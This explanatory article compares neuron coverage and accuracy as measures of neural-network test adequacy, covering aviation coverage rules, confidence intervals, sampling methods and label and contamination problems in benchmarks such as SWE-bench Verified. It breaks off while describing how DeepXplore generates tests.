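# Coverage Criteria and Accuracy as Measures of Neural Network Test Adequacy

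## What a test set can show about a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "car", by a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training procedure uses examples to set most of the numbers. Nobody can work out in general what the program will do by reading those numbers, so engineers judge it mainly by running it on a collection of inputs called the *test set*.

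Engineers can take two different measurements from such a run. *Accuracy* is the share of labelled test inputs that the network answers correctly. *Coverage* is the share of the network's internal parts that the test inputs activate, under a stated definition of activation. Coverage comes from software engineering, where it has long been used to indicate how thorough testing was. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that apply it to neural networks, the earliest from 2017. Whether coverage should have the same role for neural networks depends on what a network consists of and on the original purpose of coverage.

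### How a network arrives at an answer

The units of calculation in a network are its *neurons*, which sit in layers. The first layer simply holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel. Every neuron after that takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a number of its own (a *weight*), and adds up the products together with a constant, the *bias*. In the hidden layers, which lie between the first and the last, an activation function then turns the sum into the neuron's output. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

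ReLU(u) = max(0, u)

The number a neuron outputs for a given input is its *activation*. The last layer has one neuron for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one whose neuron has the largest activation.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and every bias is zero. The first hidden layer computes the sums 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the input (0, 1), these are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer takes weighted sums of those three numbers and applies ReLU again. Its first neuron has weights 2, −7 and 1, so its sum is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

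| Input | Activations, first hidden layer | Activations, second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 |

Each of the six hidden neurons is above zero for at least one of these two inputs. Checking this did not require knowing the right answers or computing the output layer.

Real networks have the same structure on a far larger scale, and no one picks the weights by hand. Training starts from examples for which someone has supplied the right answer, called the *label*, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on them. According to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the early layers of a trained image classifier tend to respond to edges and colours, and later layers to noses, wheels and headlights.

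To test a neural network, engineers usually split their labelled examples at random, train the network on one part and count its correct answers on the held-back part. Labelling the examples is the difficult part. Pei and colleagues mention software that flags malicious programs, where even a security professional has trouble labelling a program without running it. Goodloe points out in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that nothing defines precisely how a network should respond to inputs outside its examples, so good results on the held-back ones support at best a statistical argument.

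### Code coverage in ordinary software

Suppose a program of four statements calculates a landing speed in knots. It should add 15 knots if there is ice on the wings, but the programmer has typed a minus sign instead of a plus.

```
def landing_speed(weight, icing):
    speed = 100 + weight / 1000
    if icing:
        speed = speed - 15
    return speed
```

Suppose a tester runs the program on fifty different weights, always with `icing` set to false. All fifty outputs are correct. The minus sign is a *fault*, a defect that produces wrong outputs. It makes the speed 30 knots too low for every landing in ice, but no test executes the line that contains it. Statement coverage, the share of statements that the tests execute, is three out of four. Branch coverage is one half, because the `if` can go two ways and the tests took only one. The tester can use either measure to find the untested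 line.

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write requirements, derive tests from them, and only then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. A forum response from EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, restates the rule that tests must be derived from requirements for software levels A to D, which cover all software except that whose failure has no effect on safety. The coverage required depends on how much harm a failure could do. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) describes the requirements in the previous edition, DO-178B. Levels A to C needed statement coverage, and levels A and B also needed tests that took every decision both ways. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the tests also had to show that each condition inside a decision affects the outcome by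 itself.

The reason for this extra step is in frequently asked question 43 of a companion document, DO-248C. The analysis should "support demonstration of absence of unintended functions" (quoted in Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Tests derived from requirements can show that a program does what the requirements call for, but not that it does nothing else, because they may never run code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

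In the landing program, the engineers see the unexecuted line and go back to the requirements document. If they find the icing rule there, a test is missing. They write one that expects 155 knots for a weight of 40,000, and they find the fault when the program outputs 125. If the document doesn't mention ice, either the requirements are incomplete or the program contains a function that nobody asked for. The engineers should not write the missing test by reading the code. Hayhurst and colleagues reprint a warning from the same series of questions that a tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it outputs as the expected result. Here the tester would record 125 knots as the expected result, and the faulty program would pass.

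Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss faults. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, a single input runs every statement of a two-line program, but the output would be the same if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Code coverage also does little to reveal a required function that nobody wrote, because there is no line to leave unexecuted. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, give this as the reason for checking coverage of the requirements as well as the code.

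### Scoring the model and scoring the test set

Statement coverage is one example of a *test adequacy criterion*, a rule that says whether, or how far, a test set exercises the thing under test. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, define it as a function of a program p, a specification s and a test set t:

C(p, s, t) = r, where r lies between 0 and 1

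A larger r means more adequate testing by that criterion. A tester who picks a minimum value for r has a stopping rule, which is to add tests until the score reaches that minimum. In the mid-1970s, the computer scientists Goodenough and Gerhart hoped for a criterion that would ensure that any program which passed an adequate test was free of errors. Others soon recognised that no computable criterion meets the pair's conditions, and researchers settled for approximations. Zhu and colleagues write that the exact relationship between a criterion and the correctness of software that passes the test "remains unclear".

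They also point out that testers have to check a program's outputs against its requirements, but the adequacy score does not depend on the result, which matters a good deal for neural networks. Statement coverage would still have been three out of four if all fifty landing speeds had been wrong.

Accuracy measures how often the model is right on the test inputs, which requires labels. Coverage measures how much of the model those inputs exercise, and needs no labels. Both figures depend on the model and the test set together. Testers use accuracy to compare models on the same test set, and coverage to compare the adequacy of different test sets for the same model.

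An easy test set can yield high accuracy and still be inadequate. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. Suppose its test set holds a thousand ordinary portraits and ordinary cars, and the network classifies 990 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 99%. If the combination of "nose" and "red" leads the network to output "car", it will misclassify a picture of a clown, but this test set won't reveal the error because ordinary portraits don't contain red noses. The tester could even raise the accuracy to 100% by replacing the ten failures with easier pictures, which would make the test set worse.

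*DeepGauge* (2018), which proposed a set of coverage criteria for networks, reported that testers usually judged the adequacy of testing by accuracy on the test data, and argued that accuracy could hardly give confidence that testing had been adequate. *DeepMutation* (2018), which proposed scoring a test set by how many planted faults it exposes, similarly warned that a model with high accuracy on an inadequate test set may still fail to generalise. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) start from the same criticism in *ADEPT*, a software tool that brings the main adequacy measures together, and add a practical motive. Testers often have a large pool of candidate inputs and the money to label only some of them, and accuracy can't help them choose which ones because it can't be measured until the labels exist.

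### Where the comparison with code strains

Measuring ordinary code coverage on a network's source code is close to pointless. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. A network's source code is largely a routine for multiplying and adding, with few explicit branches, so it runs in much the same way for any input. The activations, however, differ from one input to the next. The same single inputs gave less than 10% *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Pei and colleagues justify counting neurons by noting that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on later layers, which makes it a little like a statement that never ran.

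Neuron coverage is only loosely comparable to statement coverage, because a statement either runs or does not, while activation is a matter of degree and someone has to decide how much counts. A perfect score can also be very easy to reach. Two inputs were enough in the six-neuron example above, with the threshold at zero, and Sun and colleagues note that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. Goodloe writes that activating every neuron is not difficult, "but not very meaningful either". A test set with a perfect score could also miss the case in the clown picture. If a portrait activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, both count as covered even though no input has activated them together. Statement coverage has a similar weakness in ordinary code, which is part of the reason Level A software needs more than that.

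The loss of written requirements seems the more serious problem. In the landing program, an unexecuted line was useful because the engineers could look up what it was supposed to do. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers it practically impossible to trace a network's weights to specific functions, since an algorithm tuned them and people cannot generally make sense of the values. If a neuron stays at zero throughout a test set, it may respond to something the tests should have included, to something harmless, or to nothing the network will ever meet, and engineers have no document that they can check to find out which. Often there is no real specification of the whole task either. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, other than a great many pictures of hummingbirds.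 Perhaps tellingly, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) replaces the specification s with a set of "test objectives" when it adapts Zhu and colleagues' definition to networks. A tester can measure an objective such as "every neuron should exceed zero", but it is not a requirement that came from the system's users.

In ordinary software, engineers can trace unintended behaviour to particular lines of code and delete them. Cofer writes in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that in a learned system, this behaviour may instead come from the training data, when an input unlike anything in that data produces a novel pattern of activations.

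Researchers disagree about how far better criteria can fix this. Sun and colleagues think they can fix a good deal of it, and designed criteria, modelled on the Level A rule, that track how a change in one layer affects the next. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that networks differ too fundamentally from human-written programs for such criteria to be a safe guide. Engineers who have tried to follow the aviation standard have so far been cautious. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a Level C system built on neural networks, excluded structural coverage of the network's source code from its scope as unrepresentative, and found no relevant metric for showing that tests cover the network's low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues note that a developer could easily meet the standard's code coverage objectives for a network, but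 would still have to do other work to look for unintended functions.

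## Measuring accuracy on labelled tests

An accuracy figure measures a network's performance on a particular set of inputs. A network that correctly reads 98% of the road signs in one collection of photographs may do much worse on the signs a particular car passes. *Operational accuracy* is the share of correct answers on the inputs the model will receive in use. Testers can't measure it exactly, because most of those inputs don't exist yet, so they estimate it from a sample.

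### Choosing and labelling the inputs

Testers first write down the conditions in which the model will be used and roughly how common each one is. For a model that reads road signs, these conditions include the roads, cameras, times of day and weather. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, argue that a test without a stated setting is meaningless, since no learning method beats all others in every possible setting. They imagine a hospital that adopts a network to judge whether MRI images show something malignant. A foreign provider trained the network on its own data, so the hospital has to find out how it performs with local patients and equipment.

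Testers then draw inputs at random from that setting, so that every input has the same chance of selection. If they instead take the first 10,000 photographs from a camera installed in June, they will measure the network's accuracy only in summer.

The hospital can collect plenty of scans, but labelling them may require biopsies to find out whether growths are malignant. Labellers should not see the network's answers first, because they may accept a plausible one. Hayhurst and colleagues give a similar warning about testers who read the code before writing the expected result.

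With the labels in place, testers run the model on the sample and compute its accuracy.

### Attaching an interval

Suppose the network reads 9,800 of 10,000 signs correctly. Another random 10,000 would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For an observed accuracy p on n independent inputs, the textbook formula is

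p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a measured accuracy of p = 0.98 on n = 10,000 labelled inputs, the standard error is 0.0014 and the 95% confidence interval is 98% ± 0.27 percentage points. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many labelled inputs.

The textbook formula is poor for small samples and for very accurate models. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often different intervals contain the true value, and the textbook one falls consistently short of 95%, most badly when the sample is small and the accuracy high. The *Wilson interval* usually stays within 2.5 points of the promised 95%. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

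(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is not p itself. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this helps to keep the interval from shrinking to nothing or running past 0% or 100%. Both can happen with the textbook formula:

| Correct answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 97.7% to 98.3% | 97.7% to 98.3% |
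| 196 of 200 | 96.1% to 99.9% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
| 57 of 60 | 89.5% to 100.5% | 86.3% to 98.3% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |

The result of 57 out of 60 comes from *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of networks that classify autism from brain data. The paper cautions that the interval applies to one fixed model. The interval does not account for how retraining the network might change the result, any advantage from having picked the best of several models, or effects shared by patients from the same site.

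Shared effects matter because both formulas assume independent inputs, as does the exact Clopper–Pearson interval that *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists as an alternative. Test inputs often come in related groups. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from finance exams, some questions share one introductory text, so a model that misreads the text may get several wrong. The problem is worse with video. If the 10,000 signs came from 100 drives, and the network got either all or none of the signs in each drive right, the testers would effectively have only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be about ±2.7 points instead of ±0.27. It is safer to resample whole drives, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* resamples whole participants, and measure how much the accuracy varies.

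Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, so the upper bound is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 3,000 the bound is just under 0.1%. It is approximately 3/n, so testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. If one of the 3,000 trials failed, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, and testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. How low the bound must be depends on how much harm a failure can do.

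### Breaking the result down

A network with 98% overall accuracy can still perform very badly in some conditions. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sign photographs were taken at night. The network could read 9,700 of the 9,800 daytime signs correctly but only 100 of the 200 night signs, and its overall accuracy would still be 98%. Testers therefore report accuracy separately for each condition that might matter, with an interval for each. If the network instead read 196 of the 200 night signs correctly, its measured night accuracy would be 98%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 95%. Testers should choose the conditions before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough small groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

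The errors also differ in severity. Reading a 50 sign as 60 is a smaller error than missing a stop sign, but both lower accuracy by the same amount. When a network's output is a number, testers can sort the errors by size. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) did this for networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. In random samples of 200 images, one network was off by 12.5 degrees or more on about 18 images, and roughly half of those errors were under 15 degrees. When the output is a category, someone has to rank the possible confusions by the harm they would cause, which requires knowledge of the whole system the network serves.

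Measuring accuracy separately for each condition, such as night driving, requires many labelled images. If night accuracy is about 98%, measuring it to within one point takes about 750 night images. If only 2% of driving happens at night, a random sample would need about 37,500 images to include that many.

### Getting more from each label

Testers can instead draw the 750 night images separately and then give them their proper weight. This is *stratified sampling*. They divide the pool of unlabelled inputs into groups, measure accuracy in each one, and combine the results in proportion to each group's share of the pool:

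overall accuracy = (share of group 1 × accuracy in group 1) + (share of group 2 × accuracy in group 2) + …

Stratified sampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. Suppose a network gets every input right in the easy half of the pool and 60% right in the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and the variance of a single randomly chosen answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance is zero within the easy half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within the hard half, for an average of 0.12. The remaining 0.04 comes from chance variation in how many easy and hard inputs a random sample contains. Taking exactly half the sample from each group removes that variation, so 75 labels give as precise an estimate as 100 labels chosen at random from the whole pool.

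Li and colleagues see the same principle behind code coverage. Inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester needs few from each part, and requiring high coverage leads to tests of rarely used parts, where errors may go unnoticed. In statistical terms, these parts are strata. A neural network has no branches that could define strata, so they use the activations in the last hidden layer. They divide each neuron's output range into 20 equal sections and look for a sample that is spread across the sections in the same proportions as the whole pool. Their algorithm starts with 30 random inputs and repeatedly adds the best match from 300 random groups of five.

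Li and colleagues show that their calculation becomes a search for maximum coverage if one treats every combination of sections as equally common in use. A test set chosen for coverage therefore gives rare activation patterns as much weight as common ones. That may be useful for finding faults, but the plain accuracy on such a test set is not an estimate of operational accuracy.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, classify photographs or steer a car. In some, they corrupted the training labels or altered the test images. The variance of their estimate was between 0.375 and 0.708 times that of simple random sampling, so about half as many labels gave the same precision. The reduction was smallest, about 30%, for a digit-reading network that was already 98.7% accurate.

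They also tried grouping inputs by the network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. They took only 20% of the sample from the most confident 80% of the pool and the rest from the less confident inputs, where they expected the errors to be. For well-trained digit readers, the variance was 0.2 to 0.4 times that of random sampling. When they swapped pairs of digit labels in the training data, so that the networks were confidently wrong, the variance rose to about 3 to 4 times that of random sampling. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, a group with 80% of the weight and 20% of the labels contributes 0.8²/0.2 = 3.2 times the variance of a random sample on its own. Grouping by confidence therefore works poorly when a network is confidently wrong, which is the situation that operational testing should detect.

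If a network is very accurate, engineers also learn little about what to fix from a sample that mirrors everyday use. At 99% accuracy, about 99% of the inputs they label are ones the network already gets right. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) reports that 18 out of 30 random samples for a very accurate digit reader contained no errors. The paper's method, DeepEST, selects inputs that seem likely to be misclassified more often, then corrects the accuracy estimate for the uneven sampling.

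For example, suppose 100 images in a pool of 1,000 look suspicious. The network gets 30 of these wrong and 9 of the other 900, so its true failure rate is 3.9%. A tester who labels 50 suspicious images and 50 others will find, on average, 15 failures in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The raw failure rate of 15.5% is far too high. To correct this, the tester counts each failure among the suspicious images as 2, because 50 were sampled from 100, and each failure among the others as 18, because 50 were sampled from 900. This gives 15 × 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 39 failures in 1,000, or 3.9%. The estimate is right on average, and the tester has about four times as many failures to study as a random sample of the same size would provide. But a single failure among the unsuspicious images raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points.

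DeepEST chooses its inputs one at a time, starting with a random one. It then usually follows a signal of likely failure, such as low confidence or activations far from those of the training data, but one time in five it picks at random to avoid getting stuck in an unproductive area. At each step it divides the outcome by the input's probability of being picked, and the final estimate is the average over the steps.

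Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five pairs of networks and datasets, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions each. One digit reader made 132 errors in a pool of 10,000. DeepEST guided by confidence found 65 of them on average, and Li and colleagues' method found 2. For a much less accurate network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, DeepEST found 131 errors and Li and colleagues' method found 56. However, this version of DeepEST gave less precise accuracy estimates than Li and colleagues' method in all five cases. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data gave more precise estimates than Li and colleagues' method in three of the five cases, but it found fewer errors than the version guided by confidence alone, including only 24 with the digit reader.

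*DeepSample*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reported a larger comparison of eight sampling methods on 11 networks, with 33,000 runs. The results were less favourable to DeepEST and to Li and colleagues' method. Stratified random sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling in 12. Li and colleagues' method was among them in four, all for networks that steer a car, and DeepEST in none. Most methods did not differ significantly in precision, but DeepEST was one of two that were often worse. It still exposed the most failures in seven of nine classification comparisons. A simpler scheme picks each input with a probability proportional to its suspicion score. In almost every comparison, it gave one of the best compromises between precision and the number of failures found.

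Random or stratified sampling seems better for a tester who needs a reliable accuracy estimate for a release decision. Unequal sampling is more attractive when the team also plans to retrain the model on its errors.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Some methods need no new labels. In *Aries*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) run each input through the network 50 times with some neurons randomly switched off, and record how often the most common answer appears. If all 50 runs agree, the input is probably far from the boundary between two answers. They sort the labelled test inputs into buckets by agreement and measure the accuracy in each bucket. They then sort the new, unlabelled inputs the same way and assume each bucket has the same accuracy as before.

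Suppose three buckets have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. They hold 200, 300 and 400 of the old inputs, so the old accuracy is 72.2%. They hold 300, 400 and 500 of the new inputs, so the first estimate of the new accuracy is (180 + 280 + 400)/1,200 = 71.7%. Hu and colleagues found that this kind of estimate tends to be too high, so they average it with another that tends to be too low. The top bucket's share of inputs fell from 44.4% to 41.7%, and reducing the old accuracy in the same proportion gives a second estimate of 67.7%. The average of the two estimates is 69.7%.

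The experiments covered two sets of photographs, four networks and 13 kinds of alteration, such as added brightness. The estimates were between 0.03 and 2.60 percentage points away from the true accuracy, a small error for a method that needs no new labels. However, brightening a photograph does not change its correct label, and the method depends on the earlier relation between agreement and correctness still holding.

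Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, tested a case where that kind of relation fails. They monitored a digit-recognition network with SelfChecker, a tool that uses the network's internal layers to estimate whether each answer is correct. Halfway through the experiment, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data. True accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.70, while SelfChecker's estimate stayed at about 0.87. The images looked the same as before, so SelfChecker could not detect from the network's layers that the correct answers had changed.

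A checker with outside knowledge did much better. Each digit arrived on one of three forms, and each form allowed only certain digits. A checker that included this rule estimated the accuracy at 0.68, which triggered a labelled sample of 500 inputs. The sample gave an estimate of 0.71, and after three rounds of retraining on the new labels the accuracy reached 0.89. This was a small demonstration with invented forms, but it is sensible to use a continuous estimate that needs no labelling as an alarm and have people label a sample when it goes off. If the alarm does not go off, that is weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

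### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval for accuracy accounts only for the random choice of test examples. If some labels are wrong, a larger test set narrows the interval but doesn't remove the error they cause. When 2% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 98%.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test for language models, which are neural networks trained on text, shows how large this error can get. The test has 500 problems, each taken from a real issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the project's code so that the code passes a set of tests the model cannot see. These hidden tests serve as the label. Epoch AI, a research group that runs such evaluations, says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers helped check the problems, with three reviewers for each. Even so, Epoch AI had estimated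 that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and it now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

The true share appears to be higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for functionality that the description did not include.

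OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

Automatic grading can also be too generous. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some rejections were for poor style and others for code that did not solve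 the problem. Testers should decide before they start labelling whether "correct" means passing the tests or being fit for use, because that determines whether the rejected changes count as errors.

Leaked test items raise scores. SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public text. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and one could do so from the task's identification number alone. Leaks can also raise scores on items with faulty labels. If a hidden test requires a name that the problem doesn't mention, a solver working only from the problem will fail, but a model that has seen the original fix may know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one of them its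 reasoning referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

Accuracy also changes when the inputs do. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the ResNet-50 network classified 75.9% of a standard set of photographs correctly, but only 68.8% of the same photographs at lower resolution. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs change much less visibly. *DeepSample* cites work by Recht and colleagues in which classifiers lost between 3% and 15% of accuracy on new images for one well-known test and 11% to 14% for another. These losses fall well outside an interval of ±0.27 points around the old figure.

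The last problem is measuring accuracy from a single run. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right across all the variants and repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

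Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot one question needs only that answer to be correct, but an automated process with 20 steps, each 98% likely to succeed, will complete all of them only 67% of the time if the errors are independent. The overall scores also hid a weakness in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than it did with text.

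None of these percentages is an operational accuracy. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model from a panel of five had got it wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be. The exam is also smaller than it looks, because a score that counts families rests on only 136 of them. For a score of about 92%, the interval is roughly ±4.6 points. Running the same questions again would measure a model's consistency on those 136 families more precisely, but only new families could reduce the uncertainty about the rest.

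## Measuring neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 along with DeepXplore, a tool that generates test inputs to raise this coverage. A tester runs the test set through the network, records the activations and counts the neurons whose activation passed a threshold. Two testers can get very different figures for the same network and test set because the definition leaves several choices open.

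### The formula

If N is the set of all neurons, T is the test set, t is the threshold and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, then

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the calculation with a network that has five neurons in a hidden layer and one in the output layer. With a threshold of 0, four of the six neurons have activations above the threshold, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron does, and coverage falls to 1/6, or 17%. Activations of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, for instance, would give both results.

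The formula Pei and colleagues published mistakenly uses the symbol for "for all x" where the formula above has "for at least one x", although their text describes the version above. Harel-Canada and colleagues reprinted the symbol, and so did *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). *TensorFuzz* (2018) correctly says that each hidden neuron needs "some input" that makes it positive. In the small network from the first section, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) activate all six hidden neurons between them, but only one of the six is above zero on both. Code that followed the printed formula would therefore give 1/6 instead of 6/6, and adding tests could only lower the score.

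### Choices that change the figure

Raising the threshold can lower coverage but never increase it, and there is no agreed value. Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. A threshold of 0 is the closest to checking whether a line of ordinary code runs. The lecture slides *testing DNN* present a ReLU neuron as a short program that sets the output to zero and then, if the weighted sum is positive, runs a line that copies the sum into the output. At threshold 0, a neuron counts as covered when that line runs. The argument for a higher threshold is that a barely active neuron has little influence on later layers.

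Neuron coverage can depend on whether an activation equal to the threshold counts. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) counts a neuron as covered if its activation is greater than or equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 0, any single input then covers every ReLU neuron, because a ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero.

Typical activations also differ in size from layer to layer, so a threshold of 0.75 may be trivial in one layer and out of reach in another. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations where the layers had different ranges:

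scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

For the small network from the first section, this gives:

| Input | Layer | Activations | Scaled activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | First hidden | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| (0, 1) | Second hidden | 3, 0, 8 | 0.375, 0, 1 |
| (0, −1) | First hidden | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (0, −1) | Second hidden | 0, 12, 8 | 0, 1, 0.67 |

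With a threshold of 0.75, the two inputs cover all six neurons before scaling but only five after, because the first neuron in the second hidden layer never gets above 0.375.

Scaling also makes coverage depend on how a neuron's output compares with the others in its layer. The neuron with the highest output gets a 1, however low that output is, and the one with the lowest gets a 0. A layer with activations of −4, −1 and 2 becomes 0, 0.5 and 1, so the neuron with an output of −1 counts as above zero. For a layer with a single neuron, such as the output layer in Harel-Canada's example, the formula divides zero by zero, and the programmer has to decide which value to use instead.

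Testers must also decide which layers to include. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, count only hidden neurons. In Harel-Canada's example, leaving out the output neuron would change coverage from 4/6 to 3/5 if that neuron was active, or to 4/5 if it was not. Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of their image and driving networks within a minute. That measurement left out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

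The neuron count depends most on how a tester treats convolutional layers, which most image networks have. In these layers, a small grid of weights called a *filter* slides across the image and produces one output at each position. The outputs of one filter form a *channel*. A tester can count each output as a neuron or the whole channel as one neuron.

One of Sun and colleagues' networks takes 28 by 28 pixel images of digits as input. Its first layer has 20 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter fits into the image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions and produces a channel with one neuron per position, so the layer has 11,520 neurons. The network then shrinks each channel to 12 by 12, so the 40 filters of the next convolutional layer fit at 64 positions each and add 2,560 neurons. With 128 fully connected neurons at the end, the total is 14,208 hidden neurons. If each channel counts as one neuron,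 the total is only 20 + 40 + 128 = 188. The fully connected layer makes up 1% of the neurons in the first count and 68% in the second, so poor coverage of that layer would barely lower the overall score in the first count but would lower it greatly in the second.

Pei and colleagues give 1,560 neurons for DAVE-2, a network that steers a car, while Harel-Canada and colleagues give 82,669. The smaller number probably comes from counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron, and the larger from counting every position in each channel. Counting by channel requires a rule for reducing many outputs to one number. If a channel's scaled outputs at four positions are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the threshold is 0.5, the channel is covered if the rule takes the maximum but not if it takes the mean, which is 0.25. Counted by position, one neuron out of four is covered. A coverage figure is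 therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the threshold, the scaling, the layers and the unit of counting.

### How DeepXplore generates tests

Labels are expensive, and random tests leave many neurons inactive. DeepXplore addresses both problems. Instead of using labels, it compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. If two networks classify a picture as a car and a third classifies it as a face, the disagreement shows, without a label, that at least one is wrong. Software engineers call this *differential testing* and have long used it on ordinary programs.

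The tool starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks classify the same way, say as a car. It picks one network at random to be the dissenter and one neuron that no test has activated yet. It then tries to increase this score:

score = (sum of the other networks' probabilities for "car") − λ₁ × (the dissenter's probability for "car") + λ₂ × (the activation of the chosen neuron)

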